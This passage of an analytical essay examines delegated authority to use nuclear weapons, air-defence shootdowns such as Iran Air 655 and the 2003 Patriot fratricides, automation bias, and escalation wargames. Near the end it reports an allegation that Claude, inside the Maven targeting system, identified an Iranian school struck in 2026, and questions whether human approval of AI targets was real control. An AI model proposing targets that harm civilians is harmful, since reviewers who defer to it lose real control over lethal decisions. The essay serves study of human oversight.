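Eisenhower also limited how far down the ranks the authority could go. The 1957 authorisation allowed it to reach the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. By December 1958, according to the National Security Archive, he did not want officers at that level, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, to receive it without his specific approval. He had said in June that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). The officers who eventually held it included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Eisenhower asked the deputy defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet them and make sure they all understood the orders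 the same way.

### Interception and retaliation

By 1964 the instructions covered four emergencies. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised them for President Johnson that September in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*.

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | None if the delay would make defence impossible | Military targets in the air or at sea |
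| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | None if the delay would make defence impossible | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US, calling for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Bundy attributed the difference between the first two cases and the others to Eisenhower's view that nuclear use was much less serious if it hit only military forces. In the delegation model, that view gives interception a smaller *M*, the loss from a mistaken response. But a nuclear explosion above the Atlantic might have crossed a Soviet threshold even if it killed only a bomber crew.

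The conditions for retaliation were much stricter. The instructions to Strategic Air Command survive, with many deletions, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. Commanders could act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a presidential decision, and their authority lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or a successor. They had to guard against assuming it "through accident or misinformation". Retaliation also required authentication that a nuclear attack had happened, and could target only the enemy identified as responsible. Later versions may have replaced these papers.

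The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to work out in advance every possible way of contacting his superiors and to be ready to use them all. He could assume that the United States was under attack only after establishing that communications were impossible. In the surviving text, silence therefore seems to count as evidence of an attack. It is poor evidence, because equipment can fail and an enemy can jam radios without launching a missile, which is presumably why the commander had to try every channel first.

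He also had to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets. A bomber takes hours to cross an ocean, which leaves time to discover a mistake. No one can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so this safeguard became less useful as missiles replaced bombers.

### Review under Kennedy and Johnson

John F. Kennedy learned of these arrangements on 19 January 1961, the day before his inauguration, when General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book of advance authorisations from the president's emergency satchel (Burr, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, 2020). Kennedy left them in force. A year later he was more concerned about his own power to act. He asked whether he could order a strike without consulting the defence secretary or the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and how the war room would know that the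 caller was the president (National Security Archive, *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football*, 2018). Bundy responded by arranging random drills.

Johnson approved updated instructions on 26 March 1964, believing they were basically the same as Eisenhower's. Notes from his briefing on 4 March show some confusion about who would succeed him. The country had no vice president, and in the notes his power passes to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, although by law the Speaker of the House came next. This confusion was a problem because an officer's predelegated authority ended when he reached the president's successor, so everyone had to agree who that was.

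Predelegation became an election issue that autumn. Johnson's Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, spoke about it, and Johnson then declared in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him privately that this was inaccurate and recommended admitting that instructions existed for "very specialized contingencies", but Johnson did not correct the record.

The most serious flaw in the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance, came to light in 1968. If an attack killed the president or nobody could find him, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. As Burr (2012) explains in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country had launched it. At a meeting on 14 October, the defence secretary, Clark Clifford,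 proposed letting commanders respond in a limited way against one country, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons (National Security Archive, *Notes of the Meeting*, 1968). Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, agreed, saying of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Bundy's summary four years earlier had described retaliation only against the Soviet Union and only after a nuclear attack. He may have left out the most dangerous provisions, or they may have come from a separate war plan that the commanders would have followed. Burr could not establish which plan Clifford meant. Either way, a president who read only the summary would not have learned that his officers might attack a country that had done nothing. Eisenhower had worried that two torpedoes could lead to a major war, but the system he left behind could have produced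 a much larger mistake.

### What the allies knew

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned in June 1958 that the instructions were bound to leak to allied governments. He feared the allies would then try to restrict nuclear use or even expel American forces. Eisenhower insisted only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The instructions stayed secret, and Burr writes that the first published reference to them may have been in the historian David Rosenberg's work of 1983.

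Allied governments had some influence through their agreements with Washington. Authority to defend American forces abroad was subject to any applicable agreement with the host country, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* contains a similar condition. But Lay noticed that in one provision, officials had replaced a requirement for the host's consent with a reference to "applicable agreements or understandings, if any". The commander would therefore not need consent where no agreement required it. A 1961 memorandum for Kennedy described which governments Washington had to consult, and Washington's practice of deploying weapons in countries it believed it did not have to consult. By 1968 commanders received a summary of these agreements with their orders.

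The arrangement with Canada was more explicit. In March 1964, Burr reports, Johnson approved the release of American nuclear air defence weapons to Canadian forces after a surprise attack or a declaration of DEFCON 1, the highest state of alert. The two allies had agreed on conditions for a response that didn't require them to meet after an attack began.

One American general commanded both US forces in Europe and, as SACEUR, NATO's forces there. He held secret US orders while commanding troops whose governments might never have seen them. On Burr's reading, the general could have begun a nuclear response if Warsaw Pact forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons alone. Kennedy asked Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, for his views on command and control, and in January 1962 Bundy requested an assessment of Norstad's answer, according to the JFK Library's *National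 Security Action Memoranda [NSAM]* (1962).

NATO ministers addressed consultation in May 1962, in what became known as the Athens Guidelines. Allies would consult in the North Atlantic Council before using nuclear weapons, "time and circumstances permitting", but the guidelines gave them no veto. After an unmistakable Soviet nuclear attack, there would be very little opportunity to consult. A full-scale conventional attack would probably leave enough time. If a smaller attack threatened to overwhelm conventional forces, the Council would have to discuss nuclear use beforehand.

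The wording of NATO's consultation guidelines closely resembles Eisenhower's orders. If time was short, the orders let a commander act without asking the president, and the guidelines let the president act without consulting the allies. Both exceptions could apply at once. A general who could not reach Washington would probably not have waited for the North Atlantic Council, and under these rules an ally could lose its consultation because of a broken telephone line in another country.

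### Dual control and coded locks

The alliance also used physical controls. Under dual control, an ally operated the aircraft or missile while Americans kept custody of the nuclear warhead. This gave each government a veto over the weapon's use, which the Athens Guidelines did not. Britain's Thor missiles needed a British officer's key to launch and an American's key to arm the warhead. However, requiring a second key holder also makes it more likely that someone needed for a legitimate launch is absent or cut off.

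Custody of the weapons depended on guards, whom allied troops might have overpowered in a crisis. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, a task force under General Earle Partridge judged the safeguards for weapons under American control adequate, but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to other countries' forces. According to OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, Partridge reported that units could not even make final preparations for firing without authority from the American commander in Europe. He also thought "permissive links" would strengthen control.

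These devices, later called permissive action links, are coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Kennedy's memorandum on fitting them to weapons in NATO dates from June 1962, a month after the Athens meeting, and the project received the highest national priority in March 1963, as President and the Bomb's *Document Library* shows. An ally, a thief or a disobedient officer may hold a locked bomb and still be unable to set it off.

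Even with a lock on the weapon, someone must decide who should hold the code. If only Washington holds it, an officer who has lost contact cannot use his delegated authority. If the regional commander holds it, the lock still stops his subordinates and outsiders, but he could unlock the weapon without permission. An operations centre that sends release codes to a missile battery would face the same choice, because the battery could not fire if jamming blocked the code.

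### What Moscow delegated in Cuba

The evidence on Soviet delegation is thinner. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent General Issa Pliyev to Cuba with some 40,000 troops. Besides the medium-range missiles that caused the crisis, he had short-range Luna rockets and coastal cruise missiles with nuclear warheads that could have destroyed an American landing force.

Historians disagree about whether Pliyev could have used the tactical weapons on his own authority. At a conference in Havana in 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the operation, said that Pliyev had received advance authority to use them against an invasion. He later said that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had given this authority orally. The documents are less definite. In September 1962 the defence ministry drafted an order that would have let Pliyev use the Luna rockets if he lost contact with Moscow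 during an invasion, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not sign it. The historian Mark Kramer argued from such evidence that Pliyev had no standing authority when the crisis began.

The orders sent during the crisis are better documented. On 22 October, shortly before Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an attack with all his forces except the nuclear ones. On 27 October Moscow categorically forbade him to use tactical nuclear weapons without its permission. These telegrams withdrew an authority Pliyev already had if Gribkov was right, or confirmed that he had never had it if Kramer was. Under either account, Pliyev had no authority to use the weapons by the most dangerous days of the crisis, but he still had the weapons themselves, and nobody can know whether he would have obeyed if American troops had landed.

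A separate dispute concerns the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, later said that on 27 October its captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo before others calmed him. By Orlov's account, the captain was exhausted and harassed by American warships dropping signalling charges. Other Soviet submariners have questioned this. The story rests on memory, but even if it is wrong, a submerged boat could not ask Moscow what was going on.

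American planners knew by late October that Luna launchers were in Cuba, but they did not know that the nuclear warheads were there too. Whatever authority Pliyev had to use those warheads therefore could not deter an American invasion.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even after an attack had destroyed its leadership. The American analyst Bruce Blair made it public in 1993, and much of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces who had worked on it. Russian officers have since confirmed that it exists, but the government has not published its operating rules.

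In Yarynich's account, Perimeter was inactive in peacetime. During a crisis the leadership could switch it on, which gave provisional permission to launch. The system then checked whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and whether links to the high command had failed. Authority passed to a small crew in a protected bunker only if both were true. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Yarynich said Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, although some Western descriptions have Perimeter firing without any human decision.

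Requiring the conditions together is stricter than relying on silence alone, but the second check adds less if a single event, such as a large earthquake or a cyberattack, can disturb both. The bunker crew is a further check, though they would have little information beyond what the machine had already used.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who trusted it did not have to fire on an early warning that might be false, as one was in 1983, because retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. This is the argument for secure second-strike forces, applied to an automated system. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter an attack.

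### The nearest precedent and an untested record

Both superpowers made their most destructive delegated responses conditional on a loss of communications. An officer facing a drone can usually reach the capital, but not in time. The closest nuclear precedent is therefore Eisenhower's 1956 air defence authority, which let commanders act simply because time was short. This delegation also troubled him least, and at the December 1958 meeting he said he did not have too much reservation about anti-aircraft and anti-submarine weapons, though he asked for a careful review of how the military protected larger ones. For an allied air defence agreement, his distinction between targets is probably more useful than the orders for retaliation, but it depends on the officer identifying the aircraft correctly.

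Secrecy also caused problems inside government. Burr notes that even people writing top secret studies of command and communications could not discuss the advance authorisations. The provision for striking both the Soviet Union and China may have survived until 1968 partly because few outsiders could have spotted it. Governments need to hide some details from an enemy, but allies could still let a separate team test the orders against awkward cases such as Eisenhower's torpedoes.

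No commander is known to have used a nuclear weapon under delegated authority, but this is weak evidence that the arrangements were safe. Even if they had carried a 5% chance each year of mistaken nuclear use, there would have been a 54% chance of no such use in the twelve years from 1956 to 1968. The absence of a Soviet attack also doesn't show that predelegation deterred one, since the Soviet Union had many other reasons not to attack and may not have known about the orders. The later history of the orders is uncertain. When the first papers came out in 1998, *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, in the Los Angeles Times, cited unnamed sources who said that some elements of predelegation still existed. The White House declined to comment.

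## What happened when air defences and warning systems had minutes to decide

Unlike nuclear commanders, air defence crews have fired many times under authority granted in advance, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their mistakes almost second by second.

The table compares five shootdowns. The evidence on the Iranian airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed comes mainly from the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The evidence on the British Tornado comes mainly from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). For the American F/A-18, only summaries of classified inquiries are public. Iranian investigators wrote the main account of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot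 down near Tehran. The most recent case has the least evidence. A release from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during the Iran war. *US F-15 Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait, All Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed the losses the same morning.

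| | Iran Air 655, July 1988 | RAF Tornado, March 2003 | US F/A-18, April 2003 | Flight 752, January 2020 | Three US F-15Es, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held authority | The ship's captain, in self-defence; his superior agreed | The Patriot crew, in self-defence | A Patriot unit defending against ballistic missiles | A command centre; the operator fired without its permission | Kuwaiti air defences; rank not public |
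| Time available | About 3 min 40 s, with under 1 min at the end | About 1 min | Not public | Under 1 min; an Iranian general said 10 s | Not public |
| What the machine displayed | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and one stray military code | An anti-radiation missile coming at the battery | A ballistic missile | A target on a false bearing, from a misaligned radar | Not public |
| What the crew believed | A diving F-14 fighter | An incoming missile | An incoming missile | A cruise missile | Not public |
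| Deaths | 290 | 2 | 1 | 176 | 0 |
| What the other side did next | Iran alleged a deliberate attack and later sued | Britain held an inquiry and shared evidence with the US | Same country; the US reviewed Patriot | Ukraine, Canada and others sought redress in court | The US thanked Kuwait for its support |

Unlike in the other cases, the operator who shot down Flight 752 had no valid authority to fire. By Iran's account, his message to the command centre did not get through, and he fired without an answer. His unit had moved and not realigned its radar, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching Tehran. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation, yet it left its airspace open. A rule that requires permission does little if the operator can fire without it, which was also the weakness of nuclear predelegation.

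### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

William Rogers, captain of the USS Vincennes, could fire in self-defence without asking permission. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit an American frigate, USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and revised rules then allowed captains to fire before an attacker did. On 3 July 1988 Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.

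At 06:47 GMT the ship's radar picked up Flight 655, 87 km away and climbing out of Bandar Abbas. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Another checked the airline timetable, but the flight was running late. At 06:50 a device that reads aircraft transponders briefly showed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and reports of an F-14 spread through the control room. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the device was still receiving signals from near the airfield because he had to move its range setting by hand. The ship's main computer held only a civilian code for the aircraft.

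At 06:51 Rogers told the task force commander that he intended to fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turned away, and asked him to concur. The commander agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. In the earlier delegation model, consultation helps because a government approves fewer mistaken shots than a commander does. Here consultation was quick but added almost nothing, because the task force commander had no usable live data link and had to rely on reports from the Vincennes. At about the same time, an officer in the control room jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

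The aircraft passed the 37 km line at 06:52, and Rogers held his fire. In the next minute a petty officer began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was losing height, but the computer recorded it climbing through 11,000 and then 12,000 feet. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, and his air defence adviser did not check the figure on his own console because he trusted his team. Rogers turned the firing key at about 06:54, and the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, 15 km from the ship.

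Two Navy medical specialists attributed the altitude reports to "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is sure of an attack unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. The inquiry also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer had called out the falling range and others had mistaken it for altitude.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because he had to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile until he had evidence that it wasn't. If Crowe was right, that default did more harm than the wrong altitude. The airliner was expected to show it was harmless by answering the radio, but its pilot was busy with the climb and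 probably not listening to the distress frequency. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. In June, an airliner that turned as USS Halyburton instructed nearly collided with another.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He noted that it gave off no fighter radar signals and that an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. But it was not heading for his ship, so a wrong guess would have put him in less danger.

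The inquiry was limited because the American military was investigating itself and did not have the flight recorder. Crowe also acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. The inquiry's technical findings are harder to dispute because they rest on recorded data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

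### One minute in Kuwait

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made a different mistake by believing its computer, which was wrong. Patriot is an American ground-based missile system with a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on it for decades, explains these modes in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington research organisation.

On the night of 22 March 2003 the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The electronic system that should have identified it as friendly had probably lost power, and its crew got no cockpit warning. When the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot battery's screen showed such a missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.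 They sent an electronic challenge, got no reply and fired.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. The battery had also not loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from around the world, and much tighter criteria would have suited the known Iraqi threat. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

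American investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, and nobody was disciplined (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but concluded that the rules were not robust enough. The crew had the authority to fire and applied the conditions for firing correctly, but too many harmless aircraft could meet those conditions.

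In another incident that spring, an American Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed the Patriot's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Each side's defensive measures looked like an attack to the other.

### The engagements that went right

Lists of accidents leave out the engagements that hit the right target. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the other as a probable success. None of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

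Two of the 11 engagements were mistakes, a rate of 18%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amount to one per 20,500 sorties. That rate matters to a pilot, but an officer deciding whether to fire needs the error rate per engagement. The gap between the rates reflects the base-rate problem, since the Board estimated roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

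The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended more operator control. That would probably have helped protect the Tornado, but it might have slowed the response to the nine real missiles. The published summary does not say how many of those a slower crew would have missed.

In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. The Israeli military claimed that it and its partners intercepted 99% of them, though some ballistic missiles hit an air base. No airliner is known to have been shot down that night, although aircraft and ships from several countries took part in the defence. The drones took hours to arrive, and Israel and several neighbours closed their airspace, which removed most of the harmless aircraft a crew could have mistaken for targets. Ukraine, which has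 also intercepted many drones, has kept its airspace closed to civil flights since 2022. In the summer of 1988, by contrast, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one Gulf control centre in a week.

Closing an airspace does not protect friendly aircraft. According to CENTCOM, the F-15Es went down during combat that included Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, so Kuwait's defenders had real targets mixed with friendly ones. Nobody has published how many shots they fired in those days, so no error rate is available.

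### How approval becomes a formality

Hawley traces the Patriot crews' automation bias, their unwarranted reliance on the computer, to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this. The air defence branch taught crews by rote drill and often put inexperienced people in key positions. The branch prized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

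As engineers added functions to Patriot, the crew's job changed from operating the weapon to supervising it. Crews who had once worked out what an object was before acting now saw the system's answer first and had to find a reason to reject it. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, explain this using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slower analysis. Under a deadline, people tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. The machine's proposal also acts as an anchor, keeping later judgements close to it. Experiments have found this anchoring effect in aviation and other work done under time pressure.

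Fear of blame can also lead officers to defer to the computer, because an officer who wrongly overrides it takes the blame alone, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the system.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that comes from the threat, such as a missile in flight, from pressure that commanders create. Their example of commander-created pressure is Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza. Unnamed Israeli sources told journalists that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum, the Israeli military rejected the reports as baseless and said its systems aid human analysis.

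If the figure of 100 targets a day is right, reviewing each one for half an hour would take 50 hours of work a day, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts. An army could staff such a review if it wanted to. More staff would not have helped the Patriot crew, because it had only a minute to decide.

A commander can test whether approval has become a formality by comparing how often reviewers reject proposals with how often the proposals are wrong. The same disputed reports put the error rate in Gaza at about 10%. If that were correct, reviewers who rejected only one proposal in 100 would have let through at least nine in ten errors. Approval can also fail without automation bias. In the Vincennes case, Rogers's superior approved the shot based on a human report, which he could not check either.

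### What Petrov did

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when the computer reported an American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

Petrov later said he had reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the warning system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He judged the alarm against his own idea of what an attack should look like, but he was not certain, and later put the odds that it was real at about even. The Patriot crew probably had less knowledge of its own to check the screen against, because its training had focused on recognising generic threats rather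 than spotting false alarms.

Petrov's role is easy to exaggerate. He had no authority to launch anything, and the people he reported to, who would have advised the leadership, might have rejected the warning themselves. The story is also famous because he was right. Restraint failed on the USS Stark, whose crew did not treat the approaching Iraqi jet as a serious threat until it was too late.

Faster software might not have made Petrov's task easier because, as Amoroso and colleagues argue about nuclear warning, the time saved may be used to check the answer. His independent check was ground radar, which can detect a missile only once it rises above the horizon. An algorithm that reported the launch a minute sooner would have made him wait a minute longer for the radar evidence.

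### AI decision support in the 2026 Iran war

The United States used a decision-support system called Maven in its war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026. Maven helps operators identify targets and sends proposed strikes up the chain of command for approval. Küsters and Conradie (2026) say in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for the European think tank cep, that Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. They write that people formally held the power to approve or veto every AI-generated target, but they doubt that this amounted to real control.

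Claims about the Iran war's tempo are easier to find than evidence about mistakes. The Cove describes an illustrative scenario in which an officer has 90 seconds to approve an AI-derived strike, but that figure was not measured in Iran. Speed alone does not show that mistakes increased. Investigators would also need to know how many targets the system proposed, how many proposals reviewers rejected and how many strikes hit the wrong target. No such figures appear to be public.

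The most serious alleged error was the strike on an elementary school on the first day. Iranian media reported 175 deaths, most of them children. Küsters and Conradie write that it appears increasingly certain that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article. The article's headline, that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is far more worrying, hardly supports their claim, which should count as an allegation until an inquiry publishes the targeting record. Küsters and Conradie also find no evidence that AI-enabled targeting has reduced civilian casualties, as its supporters say it could.

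The supply of the software was also uncertain, because the US government ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February and the dispute was still in the courts in April, according to The Cove. The Cove suggests that armies repeat their legal review of a decision-support system whenever someone updates or replaces the underlying model. The same applies to any authority that a government delegates based on tests, because those tests measured the old model's error rate.

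### Whether accidents start wars

None of the five shootdowns in the table started a war, but most of them provide little evidence about whether an accident could. The Tornado, the F/A-18 and the F-15Es were shot down by their own side during a war that was already under way. Iran shot down Flight 752 during a dangerous confrontation with the United States, but the airliner was Ukrainian, so the United States had no loss of its own to avenge.

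Iran Air 655 and the Stark are better tests. Iran accused the United States of attacking the airliner deliberately, while Washington offered to compensate the victims' families, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. Iran began a ceasefire with Iraq seven weeks after the shootdown, and some historians think its leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was about to enter that war in earnest. Some have also suspected Iran of avenging the airliner with the Lockerbie bombing in December 1988, although a Scottish court convicted a Libyan. After the attack on the Stark, Washington accepted that Iraq had made a mistake.

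Even if every accident of this kind had a 50% chance of starting a war, there would still be a 25% chance that two in a row started none. An accident can also widen a war that has already begun, as the stray bombs on London did in 1940.

In both cases governments had days or weeks to decide what to do, and they needed that time because early accounts were unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe first described Flight 655 as diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour, when it was climbing inside the corridor and flying more slowly. Iran denied for three days that it had shot down Flight 752. NDTV's *US Confirms 3 F-15 Jets Shot Down By Kuwaiti Air Defences* reported that in March 2026 Iran claimed to have shot down the F-15Es itself. Under an order to retaliate automatically against whoever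 claimed the attack, American forces would have punished Iran for Kuwait's mistake.

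## Experiments, wargames and surveys with people

Researchers can't rerun the last minutes of Flight 655 under different rules of engagement, but they can invent a crisis, put many people through it and change one detail for half of them. If the two halves respond differently by more than chance would explain, that detail probably caused the difference. In a survey experiment, each person reads a short description of the crisis and answers questions about it alone. In a wargame, people play governments or commanders and choose moves over several rounds, usually in teams.

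For decisions about predelegation, it would help to know which events people treat as crossing an escalation threshold and whether having less time makes them more likely to escalate. Researchers have learned much more about the first question than the second.

### A crisis at machine speed

RAND built a wargame to examine whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make the decisions. In the scenario, China is the leading power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the lead author, describes the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

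The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, has described the game move by move. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack then cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system that advised its commanders, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watched, and then its AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American side.

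When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine. These were the first deaths, and Wong says they "really raised the temperature". China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The game ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

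RAND's report on the game, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players' moves only partly support this. The allies sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable, which seems deliberate, and their automatic missile defences do not seem to have provoked anybody. The machines' clearest effect was to confuse the American side, which could not work out what a one-ship blockade was for. RAND also drew its findings from a single game, with no slower version for comparison, and players choosing moves around a table have to imagine machine speed.

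RAND's other main idea is that the risk of escalation depends on whether people or machines make the decisions, and which of them are exposed to attack. In the game, China left many decisions to AI but had people aboard its ships and submarines, while Japan and the United States kept people in charge and sent machines forward. RAND considers the allied mix less likely to lead to escalation, because people can stop a mistake and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation points out a disadvantage: the allies spent the game reacting while China chose when to escalate.

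Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, much as Schelling's theory of commitment would suggest. China began its blockade soon after the exercise with the automatic missile defences, so the signal does not seem to have worked. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. If a government switches its batteries to automatic as a warning, the opponent's software may therefore treat the change as preparation for an attack.

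### Whether anyone was on board

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested more rigorously how much deaths matter. He asked national security professionals to plan a response to an enemy shooting down an American military aircraft. He told some randomly chosen groups that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew, and kept the rest of the scenario the same. He ran the games several times with different people and checked the results with a survey experiment on military officers.

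No team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk he gave there. The report doesn't say how many teams played, but even with only a few, such a clean split is unlikely to be luck. If three of six teams would have retaliated whatever they lost, the chance of randomly assigning exactly those three to the crewed-aircraft group is 1 in 20. With five of ten teams, it is 1 in 252.

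Lin-Greenberg offers two explanations. A government that has lost only a machine sees less need to weaken its rival or protect its own reputation for resolve. Its officials are also less angry, and angry people accept more risk to avenge a harm.

Real incidents fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump said that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference". These incidents differed in other ways too, so they are weaker evidence than the wargames. But the Turkish cases suggest that Russian leaders, like Lin-Greenberg's American players, may have a higher threshold for retaliating over a drone than over a crewed aircraft.

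In the delegation model, this means *M*, the loss from a mistaken response, is lower if the target is a drone. A government could reasonably let a more junior officer fire at uncrewed aircraft than at crewed ones. The officer would still have to tell the two apart, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait mistook a Tornado with two people aboard for a missile.

Lin-Greenberg told a Boston audience that drones also make leaders more willing to start confrontations, so clashes become more frequent, though usually less intense. If, for illustration, losing a crewed aircraft led to wider fighting 20% of the time and losing a drone only 2%, drones would reduce the overall risk of wider fighting unless they made shootdowns more than ten times as common.

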